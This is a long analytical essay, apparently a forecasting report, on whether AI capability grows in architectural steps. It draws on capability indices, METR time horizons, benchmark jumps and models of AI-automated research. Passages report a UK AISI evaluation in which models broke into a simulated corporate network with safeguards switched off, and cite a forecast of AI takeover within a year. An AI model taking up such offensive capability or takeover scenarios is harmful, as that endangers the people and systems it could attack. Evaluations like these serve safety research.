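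Efficiency estimates for language models mostly end in 2023. For later years, the best general measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research organisation Epoch AI produces it by combining scores from many tests into one scale. GPT-4 scores 126 on it, and GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, scores 150.

The first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year among conventional models. The table compares individual models with the trend for conventional models. The last column gives the top of Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting conventional model.

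| Model | Release | Kind | Score | Conventional trend | Top of expected range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Conventional | 126.2 | 123.0 | 130.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | Conventional | 130.0 | 131.1 | 136.5 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | Reasoning | 136.6 | 132.6 | 137.7 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Reasoning | 142.7 | 134.3 | 139.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Conventional | 137.6 | 135.6 | 140.4 |

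When o1-mini appeared, its score was high but still within the expected range for a conventional model. Three months later, o1 scored 8.4 points above the trend, clearly outside that range. That lead equals about 16 months of progress at the conventional pace. Someone watching this index would have needed a few months to be confident that a jump had happened.

Reasoning models brought a small step followed by faster growth. On the day o1-mini came out, the two trend lines were 4.7 points apart, which is about nine months of progress at the old pace or four months at the new one. By June 2026, the trend for reasoning models was 18 points above where the old trend would have been. Only about a quarter of that gap was there at the start, and the rest came from the faster pace.

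That faster growth was smooth from September 2024 to June 2026, with no sign of another step in the index. Thirteen reasoning models set a new record in that period, and all were within about two points of the straight line through them. Two points is less than two months of progress.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the change of pace more formally. For each of four measures, it fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results and checked how well each one predicted the results of models released over the following six months. The measures were the index, a collection of mathematics tests, a test of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, and METR's time horizon, described below. Separate lines for conventional and reasoning models predicted new results best overall on three of the four. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well, so the data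 don't prove that there was a sudden break.

WeirdML was the only measure that showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't focused their training on such conditions. Its results also go back only about a year before reasoning models. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. So the evidence doesn't show a jump across many kinds of work, which would be the clearest sign of a step.

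The timing also suggests that reasoning wasn't the only thing that sped up progress in 2024. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the change of pace on the index to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. Conventional models were already improving quickly, with their best score rising from 127.6 that April to 134.3 in October, a rate of about 12 points a year.

Part of the apparent acceleration also comes from a slow year beforehand. GPT-4 was so far ahead in March 2023 that no model beat its score until Claude 3 Opus narrowly did almost a year later. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls this a record run at the top of the index. The trend for conventional models starts with GPT-4, which makes it flatter than a trend that starts earlier. When Epoch AI used data going back to December 2021, it estimated the pace of conventional models at about 8 points a year, though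 scores from before 2023 are very uncertain.

GPT-4 is also a reason not to treat every large jump as a change of architecture. It scores 13 points higher than the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a lead twice as large as o1-mini's over the best earlier model. OpenAI never published GPT-4's design, and greater scale may explain most of the gain.

### A new architecture or a new training method?

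Reasoning models didn't require a new internal structure. The clearest comparison is between two models from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by further training the base version of V3, a conventional model it had released less than four weeks earlier. R1 has the same structure as V3 but scored 139.7, compared with 133.1 for V3. That gain equals about a year of progress at the old pace, and the margins of error don't overlap.

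The change was therefore in how the models learn and how they use computing power. Epoch AI lists three developments that came within a few months of one another. Developers relied more on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to good ones. They also had models write out their reasoning before the final answer, and they used more computing power for each answer. Because the three developments came so close together, nobody has cleanly separated their effects.

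Reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, count as a new architecture in the broad sense used here, though not in the narrow engineering sense. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that reasoning improves a model as much as a tenfold increase in the computing power used for initial training. At the baseline pace, that equals 11 months of progress, close to the nine-month gap between the trend lines. However, reasoning models need much more computing power each time someone uses them.

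Another measure, the time horizon, shows less of a break. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reports it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR gives models over a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. A model's time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete half the time. GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

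In its original data, METR found that the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. A steady exponential fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve. This period includes the first reasoning models, so their arrival didn't produce an obvious jump. Using later data, Epoch AI found that the pace increased by 40% around October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months.

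The time horizon is of little use for measuring the most recent models. METR considers any result above 16 hours unreliable because too few of its tasks are that long, a warning it added in May 2026 with its result for Claude Mythos Preview. Human testers had timed only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and METR used estimates for the rest.

The pace may have risen again after October 2025, at least at Anthropic. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's conclusion that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (roughly 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. METR was confident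 that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with research.

That would be a feedback effect and would not need a new architecture. However, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions could include an unpublished change of design, and outsiders cannot check whether they do.

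### The jumps of 2026

Scores on individual tests changed much more abruptly than the general measures in 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games with no stated rules or goals, so a player has to work out both by experimenting. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March, the leading models scored under 1%. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup in September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 70.3% in November.

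Scores were much higher with a different "harness", the software that connects a model to the game. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness. The change of harness alone raised the score by 37 points. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra later reached 100% with an adapted harness.

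OpenAI had already demonstrated this effect with an older model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense it when it became too long. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with these settings. The official harness had therefore measured only part of the model's ability.

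The rise from under 1% to 62.7% on the standard setup took only six months and is harder to explain this way. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra wrote itself compact symbolic notes on how each game worked, recording which control did what. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world, welcomed this in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), but was disappointed that so little was known about how the system worked. The notes might reflect a new architecture, or a familiar one might have learned to write them with more training.

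The other striking result comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. Its hardest test of hacking ability, Zero Energy, simulates a well-protected company network with no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's December 2026 account, OpenAI's two Astra models broke into the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

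*OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had thought the test would hold "for a lot longer". A model had first completed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April. But the conditions favoured the attackers, because the models ran without their usual safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

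Neither result came with a disclosed change of design. GPT-6 Astra came out eight weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two could differ in size, training data, amount of reinforcement learning or architecture. The general index can't show whether the jump was broad, because Epoch AI's analysis uses data from 1 September, two days before the ARC-AGI-3 result.

### Can scoring create a jump?

Pass-or-fail scoring can make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose a test asks for a ten-digit number and gives a point only if every digit is correct. If a model has the same independent chance of getting each digit right, its results would be:

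| Accuracy per digit | Average number of wrong digits | Completely correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

The model hardly seems to improve between the first two rows, although its errors fall from five to two. Its score then rises by 49 points between the middle two rows, with a smaller drop of one and a half errors.

Whether AI progress has come in steps is central to a dispute over "emergent abilities", which seem to be absent in small language models and appear suddenly in larger ones. Some researchers took them as evidence that enlarging a model can produce new abilities without warning. Critics replied that many of these jumps disappear when the scoring gives credit for partly correct answers, because the underlying skill had been improving all along.

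The critics explain the shape of many charts well, but partial credit isn't always the more relevant measure. For example, a password with nine of its ten characters correct doesn't work. If only complete success brings the harm or benefit, the sudden change is real for the people it affects, even if its cause was gradual. They would have had warning from a finer score only if somebody had known which skill to measure and at what level it would become useful.

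This explanation could account for part of the jump from zero to 100% in AISI's result. A model that succeeds 22% of the time has a one-in-twenty chance of failing twelve times in a row, which is also the chance that a model with a 78% success rate succeeds twelve times in a row. If GPT-5.6 Sol also had twelve attempts, the real change could therefore have been from about 22% to about 78%.

Even that would be a large improvement. If an attack is a long chain of stages, each with the same risk of failure, that risk must fall about sixfold to raise overall success from 22% to 78%. This would be a sixfold increase in METR's time horizon, or 2.6 doublings. The two models came out eight weeks apart, whereas 2.6 doublings would take 18 months at seven months per doubling and 13 months at five.

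The calculation is crude, because hacking differs from METR's software tasks and the stages of an attack aren't equally hard. GPT-5.6 Sol may have failed every time at the same obstacle, in which case a modest gain in one skill would have been enough to change every result. But if the stages were even roughly similar in difficulty, there was a real jump, and pass-or-fail scoring made it look larger.

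Similar doubts apply to general measures. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which one more degree always means the same increase in temperature. A test score can show which model is better at the test but not reliably how much better. Epoch AI's index combines many tests, but nobody can show that the rise from 126 to 132 was as large an improvement as the rise from 150 to 156. The straight line since 2024 might therefore hide accelerating or uneven growth in what AI can do.

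### How large and how frequent were the steps?

The table compares the best candidates for a step by converting the size of each into years of ordinary progress. For efficiency gains, it uses the baseline pace of 11.25-fold a year. For GPT-4, it uses the old and new growth rates on Epoch AI's index. For reasoning models, it gives the range from both methods.

| Candidate | Change of architecture? | Measured gain | Years of progress |
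|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | Yes, in internal structure | About 77-fold at 2017 scale | 1.8 |
| Better balance of model size and data, 2022 | Arguably, in the training recipe | 3.7-fold at 2023 scale | 0.5 |
| GPT-4, 2023 | Not disclosed | 13 points over GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.9 to 2.1 |
| Reasoning models, 2024 | Yes, in the training method | About tenfold, or 4.7 points | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Not disclosed | From no successes to success in every completed run on one hacking test | Perhaps a year or more, in one field |

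The transformer and reasoning models are the only two advances that involved a known change of architecture and brought a gain of more than about half a year on at least one estimate. They arrived seven years apart, and their average size on a log scale is 28-fold. The illustrative model in an earlier section used a 19-fold step every four years.

Two steps in the 15 years from 2012 to 2026 suggest an average gap of seven or eight years, but two steps are too few to estimate it precisely. If steps arrive at random, the 95% confidence interval for the average gap runs from about 2 to 60 years. Even if the average gap were four years, there would be a 28% chance of seeing no more than two steps in 15 years.

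Together, the two steps multiplied efficiency about 770-fold. If algorithms improved threefold a year throughout those 15 years, the steps account for 40% of the total progress on a log scale. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a much higher share to the transformer alone because they include the advantage it later gained from larger training runs. The 40% estimate includes only the gains available when each design arrived, and is well below the two thirds assumed in the illustrative model.

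## What sets the time between steps?

The transformer and the first reasoning models arrived seven years apart, and people did nearly all the research in between. AI now does a growing share of such research, so the next interval could be much shorter. For each step, researchers have to find a new design, test it at increasing scale, train a full model and deploy it. AI labour can shorten the search for a design the most and the training run the least. How far the interval shrinks depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find, how many chips are available for experiments, and whether AI can invent designs in addition to writing code.

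### Finding the idea

Skilled labour limits the search for new designs, and AI could supply far more of it than people do. *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) considers AI that can do every task in AI research. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so the chips that trained such a system could run millions of copies. The first versions might need thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one second, so ten million copies would match only a few thousand experts. Eth and Davidson expect that time to fall quickly. They guess that software would then double in efficiency every month or two, compared with about every six months when they wrote.

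But ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers its efficiency doubles, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many fit into eight months.

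The balance depends on r, the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Central estimates from past research range from 0.8 for chess programs to roughly 4 for algorithms in general. For image recognition, which is closer to today's AI, the estimate is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software is 1 to 4, because most of these figures don't count completely new abilities or better tools built around a model.

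They assume smooth improvement, but the same reasoning works for steps. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and software improves only in steps of size J. Each interval between steps is then J^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Each interval between 19-fold steps, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 19 times as long |
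| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 3.5 times |
| 1 | The same | The same |
| 1.4 | 0.82 times | 0.43 times |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 0.23 times |

When progress comes in steps, small differences in r lead to large differences in the time between them. If the first interval lasts a year, the next two last about five months and two months when r is 1.4, but 3.5 years and more than 12 years when r is 0.7.

### Testing it at growing scale

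Researchers have to test a design to learn how good it is, so a shortage of chips for experiments limits how much extra labour helps. The estimates of r come from periods when computing power was growing quickly. Eth and Davidson lower their best guess for r to between 0.5 and 2 if the stock of chips is fixed, because researchers could run fewer large experiments and would lose the easy discoveries that each new scale of hardware may have opened up.

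Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, uses a simple formula in which labour and computing power matter equally. In Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the relationship amounts to

speed of discovery ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

Ten times as much labour on the same chips makes discovery 3.2 times as fast, which would cut a four-year search to 15 months. A hundred times as much labour would cut it to about five months.

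AI could also get more out of each experiment. Eth and Davidson suggest that it could catch bugs before a run starts, stop a run once the answer is clear, and use small models to predict how large ones will behave. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. More efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, although experiments may have to get larger as the best models do.

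Small tests predict best within a familiar design. They could miss an architecture whose advantage grows with scale, as the transformer's did. The choice of measurement can also hide a gain. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) recommends using pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text, to forecast its strength after the first stage of training. But this loss doesn't depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, so it would have missed much of the gain from reasoning models.

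### Training a full model

Training the most powerful models can take months in large data centres. Adding researchers doesn't make the chips run faster, but better algorithms reduce the calculation needed. If efficiency rises 30-fold, a developer can cut the training time to a third and use the remaining factor of ten to train a stronger model.

If the first run takes T months and each later one takes k times as long as the last, all the runs together take

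T ÷ (1 − k) months

Eth and Davidson calculate that a series of training runs, the first lasting two months, would take 20 months in total if each run is 10% shorter than the last, and eight months if each is 25% shorter. Developers have to give up some of their efficiency gains to shorten the runs, so capability grows more slowly than it would without retraining. If runs can't keep getting shorter, the intervals between steps can't either, which rules out the infinite growth that Forethought describes.

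Davidson estimates that the need for training would make the path from automated AI research to superhuman AI one to three times as long. His model lets developers build on earlier training, but a new architecture usually has to be trained from scratch. Retraining therefore delays some steps more than others. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by training an existing model further, but a replacement for the transformer probably couldn't be made that way.

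Eth and Davidson also describe how these obstacles could lead to a change of architecture. If AI labour became abundant while chips stayed scarce, the field might move away from costly training altogether, towards systems that AI researchers design explicitly. A chip shortage could therefore delay the next step but also help cause it.

### Putting it to work

A new model can't speed up the next round until researchers use it. The company's own researchers can start using it soon after training, but the public may wait much longer, as it did for OpenAI's first reasoning model. If a company completed two rounds between releases, outsiders would see one larger step.

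Developers also need time to get the full benefit of a new method. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete was growing about tenfold a year by early 2026, up from about threefold before 2024. It attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning and expects a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training uses a sizeable share of computing power. A step can therefore begin with a long period of rapid growth while developers shift computing power to the new method.

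The table shows how the four stages might combine in a four-year round. The times and speed-ups are invented.

| Stage | Main limit | Time without AI | Speed-up from AI | Time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the idea | Skilled labour and difficulty | 30 months | 10-fold | 3 months |
| Testing | Chips for experiments | 12 months | 3-fold | 4 months |
| Training | Length of the run | 3 months | None | 3 months |
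| Putting it to work | Adapting tools and habits | 3 months | 3-fold | 1 month |
| **Whole round** | | **48 months** | **4.4-fold** | **11 months** |

Even if AI found ideas instantly, this round would still take eight months. In practice the stages overlap, and laboratories can test one design while training another, so steps could arrive more often than once per round.

### Is the feedback strong enough?

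Eth and Davidson give a 30% to 60% chance that software progress would keep accelerating if the stock of chips stopped growing once AI could do all AI research, and nobody deliberately slowed progress. They think acceleration is more likely if the stock of chips keeps growing.

The writer Ramez Naam is much more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), he accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but calculates that the feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. He argues that real research is harder than the tests on which AI does well, and that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources. Better AI may be needed just to stop progress from slowing. As of September 2026, he saw no sign of runaway acceleration. If his measure of feedback is comparable to r, his estimate implies a current r of 0.1 to 0.2, well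 below Eth and Davidson's range even for fixed chips.

Naam still expects AI to improve very quickly compared with other technologies, and he allows for breakthroughs. His view is compatible with a stepwise takeoff in which the time between steps depends more on growth in chips and spending than on AI's help with research.

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published six weeks later, challenged his point about acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. The result surprised some forecasters. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

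Cotra argues that research labour must speed up by much more than two times to double the pace of overall progress. If computing power for training keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast. Squaring this to allow for limited experiments gives a labour speed-up of about four to nine times. Maintaining the faster pace takes still more, because researchers use up easy ideas sooner, so she guesses that the current figure is around ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

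Other conversions give very different results. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that a fivefold labour speed-up would double overall progress, while Anthropic had earlier suggested it would take closer to fortyfold. By Anthropic's figure, the twelvefold speed-up its staff reported would fall well short of doubling progress.

The size of the acceleration is also uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and the estimate depends heavily on a few models. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examines Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model scored about eight points higher on Anthropic's capability index than one from two months earlier, a gain that had previously taken about six months. The gain may have come simply from Mythos Preview being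 a larger model, in which case *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* predicts that the faster pace will be at least partly temporary.

Mowshowitz acknowledges that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged trend, but he thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, draws attention to Anthropic's redactions and its approaching stock market listing. METR took no payment for the work, according to Bot Mutiny, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

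A faster pace for one year is strong evidence that AI is helping, but it doesn't refute Naam's main claim, because AI could speed up research for a while before rising difficulty outweighs its help. Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects it by 2030, although he has long argued that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less useful at work. If he is right about the missing abilities, a new architecture that supplied them could also strengthen the feedback.

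### Coding or invention?

The best public figure for AI's share of AI research comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic measured this by drawing about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents from July. It sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of automation from 0 to 5. At level 4, AI does most of a task from high-level instructions and people only supervise. No category reached level 5, full autonomy, but AI at least collaborated on more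 than 90% of the work.

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may overstate the change, because Claude is rating its own work and a task that moves from "collaborating" to "leading" may not have changed much. The share also doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If AI led tasks that used to take 26% of researchers' time and finished them instantly, while the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would have to come mostly from help with the other tasks. Mowshowitz reports an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and could do nearly all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining tasks are no harder to automate than the ones AI already leads.

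Anthropic distinguishes research from engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training runs. Claude took on engineering first. The company said in May that Claude had written 80% of its merged code, yet three months later Claude led only about a quarter of research and development as a whole. Eth and Davidson describe similar evidence from an older METR test, in which OpenAI's first reasoning model made progress on two of seven research tasks, both of which involved adapting existing language models. As of early 2025, they knew of no AI-designed architecture that had improved the best systems.

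AI has become much better since then, but the newer public evidence doesn't show it inventing a successor to the transformer. The doubled pace that METR reports applies mainly to tasks with clear answers. Choosing a new architecture is an open-ended problem, and it takes a long time to confirm that a choice was right. Coding help can still speed up that choice, because researchers who can build a prototype in a day can try many more ideas.

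If AI speeds up refinement much more than invention, steps become less noticeable and the takeoff looks more gradual. A 19-fold step equals 1.2 years of progress at the baseline pace but only about seven months at twice that pace. The next architecture might arrive on the same date and bring the same gain, yet stand out less because refinement is faster.

### Designs beyond the researchers' reach

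More researchers might not help if a design is too difficult for any of them to find. RussellThor, a writer on LessWrong, suggested that better architectures might require researchers above some threshold of ability. He argued that progress would stall if only people with an IQ below 90 could work on AI, and that the best human researchers might face a similar barrier at a higher level. AI could then stay near the top of the human range for some time and improve suddenly when a person or an AI found the next design.

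His example is a group of 10,000 AI researchers, each at least as capable as the smartest people. They improve their own code until 100,000 of them can run on the same chips, then stop making progress. They can't tell whether they have reached the best possible design or only the best one they can find.

RussellThor also observed that Alan Turing and John von Neumann never proposed anything like the transformer, whereas Einstein predicted gravitational waves decades before anyone detected them. This is weak evidence for a threshold of ability because, as RussellThor partly recognised, Turing and von Neumann lacked the data and computers to test such a design. Better hardware might have helped them more than greater intelligence.

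One commenter objected that evolution produced human intelligence, including von Neumann's, without understanding anything. The commenter concluded that computing power, trial and error, and some way to test the results should be enough, and that insight only saves time and computing power. RussellThor agreed that tinkering would probably work eventually, but thought that copying the brain would be much quicker. The objection is a good argument against an absolute barrier below human level. It doesn't show how long the search would take, and evolution has produced no mind far beyond ours.

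Having more researchers can make up for lower ability if each has at least some chance of success. Suppose each researcher has a one-in-a-million chance per year of finding a certain design. A thousand researchers would take a thousand years on average, but ten million AI researchers would take about five weeks. They would also need a way to pick out the right design from many wrong ones using little computation. If every serious candidate needs a large training run, the supply of chips limits the search again.

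Thresholds could also make steps merge. Suppose the next design comes within reach only after effective compute has grown by a certain factor since just before the last step. In the illustrative model, the step multiplies effective compute by 19, and ordinary progress multiplies it by 5.4 each year. If the required factor is 16,000, the next design comes within reach after four years; if it is 100, after one year. If it is 19 or less, the step alone meets the threshold, so the new AI can look for the next design as soon as it starts work.

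### When do steps spread out or merge?

| | Finding ideas | Testing and training | What a new design makes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Steps spread out** | Difficulty rises faster than research labour | Each design needs larger tests, and chips become scarce | The next design is still far out of reach |
| **Steps stay regular** | Labour keeps pace with difficulty | Tests or training runs take a roughly fixed time | Ordinary progress is still needed before the next design |
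| **Steps merge** | Labour grows much faster than difficulty | Small tests are reliable, and training runs keep getting shorter | The new AI can find the next design almost at once |

Steps can stay regular even if AI becomes extremely good at finding ideas, because testing and training may set a minimum length for each round. Labour and difficulty are unlikely to balance exactly by chance, but Eth and Davidson suggest that people could bring them close to balance. They might restrict research when progress seemed too fast and relax the restrictions when it seemed too slow, much as governments did with lockdowns during COVID-19.

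Steps merge only if every stage becomes short. If each new idea needs months of training, finding ideas within days doesn't produce a new step every few days. The exception would be a design that takes little compute to test and train, such as the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects, or a change that developers can add to an existing model. For architectures that need large tests and training from scratch, current evidence suggests that the intervals will shrink from years to months and then stop shrinking, at least until AI finds a way to train its successors with much less compute.

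## Is another change of architecture needed?

Takeoff can continue in steps only if large changes of architecture still lie ahead. Some researchers think current designs will reach superintelligence with more computing power and ordinary refinement. Others think it will require additions such as longer memory, or a different kind of system. The results of 2026 refuted several claims about what language models couldn't do. But most of those results came in fields where a computer can check the answer, so they don't settle whether current designs are enough.

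Even if language models can reach superintelligence without a new architecture, a more efficient one might reach it first, or cause a jump afterwards.

### The case for current designs

The best evidence that current designs are enough is how quickly AI has done things that sceptics thought were far off. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem in mathematics. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, reports that the proof came from patiently prompting an unreleased Anthropic model. The model's explanation of the proof is over 250,000 pages long. The community behind the proof checker Lean has verified the proof.

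*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky, who argues that after this proof one can no longer suspect AI of solving only those famous problems that happen to be easy for it. His reason is that people had named the Riemann hypothesis for three decades as the warning sign for dangerously advanced AI. He adds that a week before the proof, forecasters still expected one in 2035. He thinks the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including the work of improving AI.

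If he is right, current designs can lack some abilities of a superintelligence, as long as they are good enough at AI research to find whatever is missing.

Running enough human-level AIs might also make another change of architecture unnecessary. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that millions or billions of them, each running far faster than a person, wouldn't be superintelligent as a collective. They assume, conservatively, that the cost of a fixed AI workload falls fourfold a year. A job that costs $1 billion today would then cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Results that only a leading laboratory can afford now would become routine without any new design.

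According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Paul Christiano said in November that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. A takeover that soon would leave people hardly any time to invent a successor to the transformer and train it at full scale, so either current designs are nearly enough or AI would have to find the successor itself.

This case has two gaps. The results of 2026 may already be partly due to an undisclosed new architecture, and people still do part of the work. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) notes that human researchers set the agenda, supply the first strategies and interpret the results. No program can check the value of a research question as Lean can check a proof.

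### Extending the present line

Genewein and colleagues take a middle position. Developers today train a large transformer to predict human-made data, adjust it in several further stages, and then freeze it, so that it learns nothing lasting from use. They report a relatively broad consensus that this recipe won't reach human-level AI, and describe three kinds of addition that might:

- **Continual learning.** The model keeps learning from its own experience after release. The main difficulty is "catastrophic forgetting", where training on new material overwrites old skills.
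- **Longer memory.** A standard transformer compares every word with every other, so a text ten times as long needs a hundred times as many comparisons. Designs called Mamba and S4 need only about ten times as much work. Another approach lets the model look things up in a large external store.
- **World models.** The system learns to predict how its surroundings will respond, so that it can try out a plan internally before acting.

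They call such additions "evolutions" of the current paradigm, because many researchers are already working on them with the biggest models. A true paradigm shift would be a more drastic change, such as a completely new architecture or optimisation method. It might involve artificial neurons that fire in pulses, as brain cells do, analog computers, or models that learn by trial and error from the start instead of first imitating text. They consider such shifts "near impossible" to predict and expect them mostly in response to the current paradigm reaching its limit.

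This distinction depends more on how many people are working on an idea than on how much it would change. Mamba replaces the transformer's central mechanism but is still listed among the evolutions, while world models appear in both categories. A stepwise takeoff doesn't require a paradigm shift in this strict sense. Reasoning models belong to the current paradigm by this account, but they still produced a small step in capability, and a model that could learn on the job might produce a larger one.

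But if many laboratories are pursuing the same idea, weak versions of it will probably come first. One reader of *Foom & Doom 1*, who had worked on computer models of the brain's basal ganglia, expects AGI to look like "extra stuff stapled to an LLM" (a large language model). If so, the missing parts could be added one by one, and capabilities might continue to grow fairly smoothly.

### The case for a new design

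Thane Ruthenis (2025), in *A Bear Case*, argues that no known way of improving language models leads to AGI. In his view, they can solve only the kinds of problems whose solutions appeared in their training data, and problems very similar to those. This would explain why a model can do one task very well but fail at another that anyone capable of the first could do. Bigger models can solve more kinds of problems, but a long project in unfamiliar territory eventually requires solving problems unlike any of them.

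Later that year, in *4 scenarios and 2 modifiers* (2025), he pointed to trick riddles that people solve in a minute or so. Each new model got some of the old ones right and fell for others, even as the length of task that models could complete kept growing. He put rough probabilities on four outcomes:

| Outcome for language models | Probability |
|---|---|
| Already generally intelligent, and improving continuously towards superintelligence | 5% |
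| Not yet, but will become so abruptly as developers improve them | 10% |
| Never, but able to automate their own improvement up to some strange and powerful end point | 5% |
| Never, and people remain the limit on research (or the end point is disappointing) | 80% |

In the second outcome, capability jumps without a change of architecture. An observer could easily mistake this jump for a step, but it wouldn't help predict when the next step would come.

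In a 2023 TED talk, Yudkowsky guessed zero to two more breakthroughs the size of the transformer, which is compatible with all the positions described here. Reasoning models have arrived since then, but they probably don't count as one of these breakthroughs, because by the estimates given earlier their capability jump was at most half the size of the transformer's.

Jerry Tworek, who helped develop those reasoning models at OpenAI, once thought that scaling up reinforcement learning would lead directly to AGI. By the time he left in January 2026, he had decided that AI also needed continual learning and better perception across text, images and other media. He still expected AGI by about 2029, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled* (2026).

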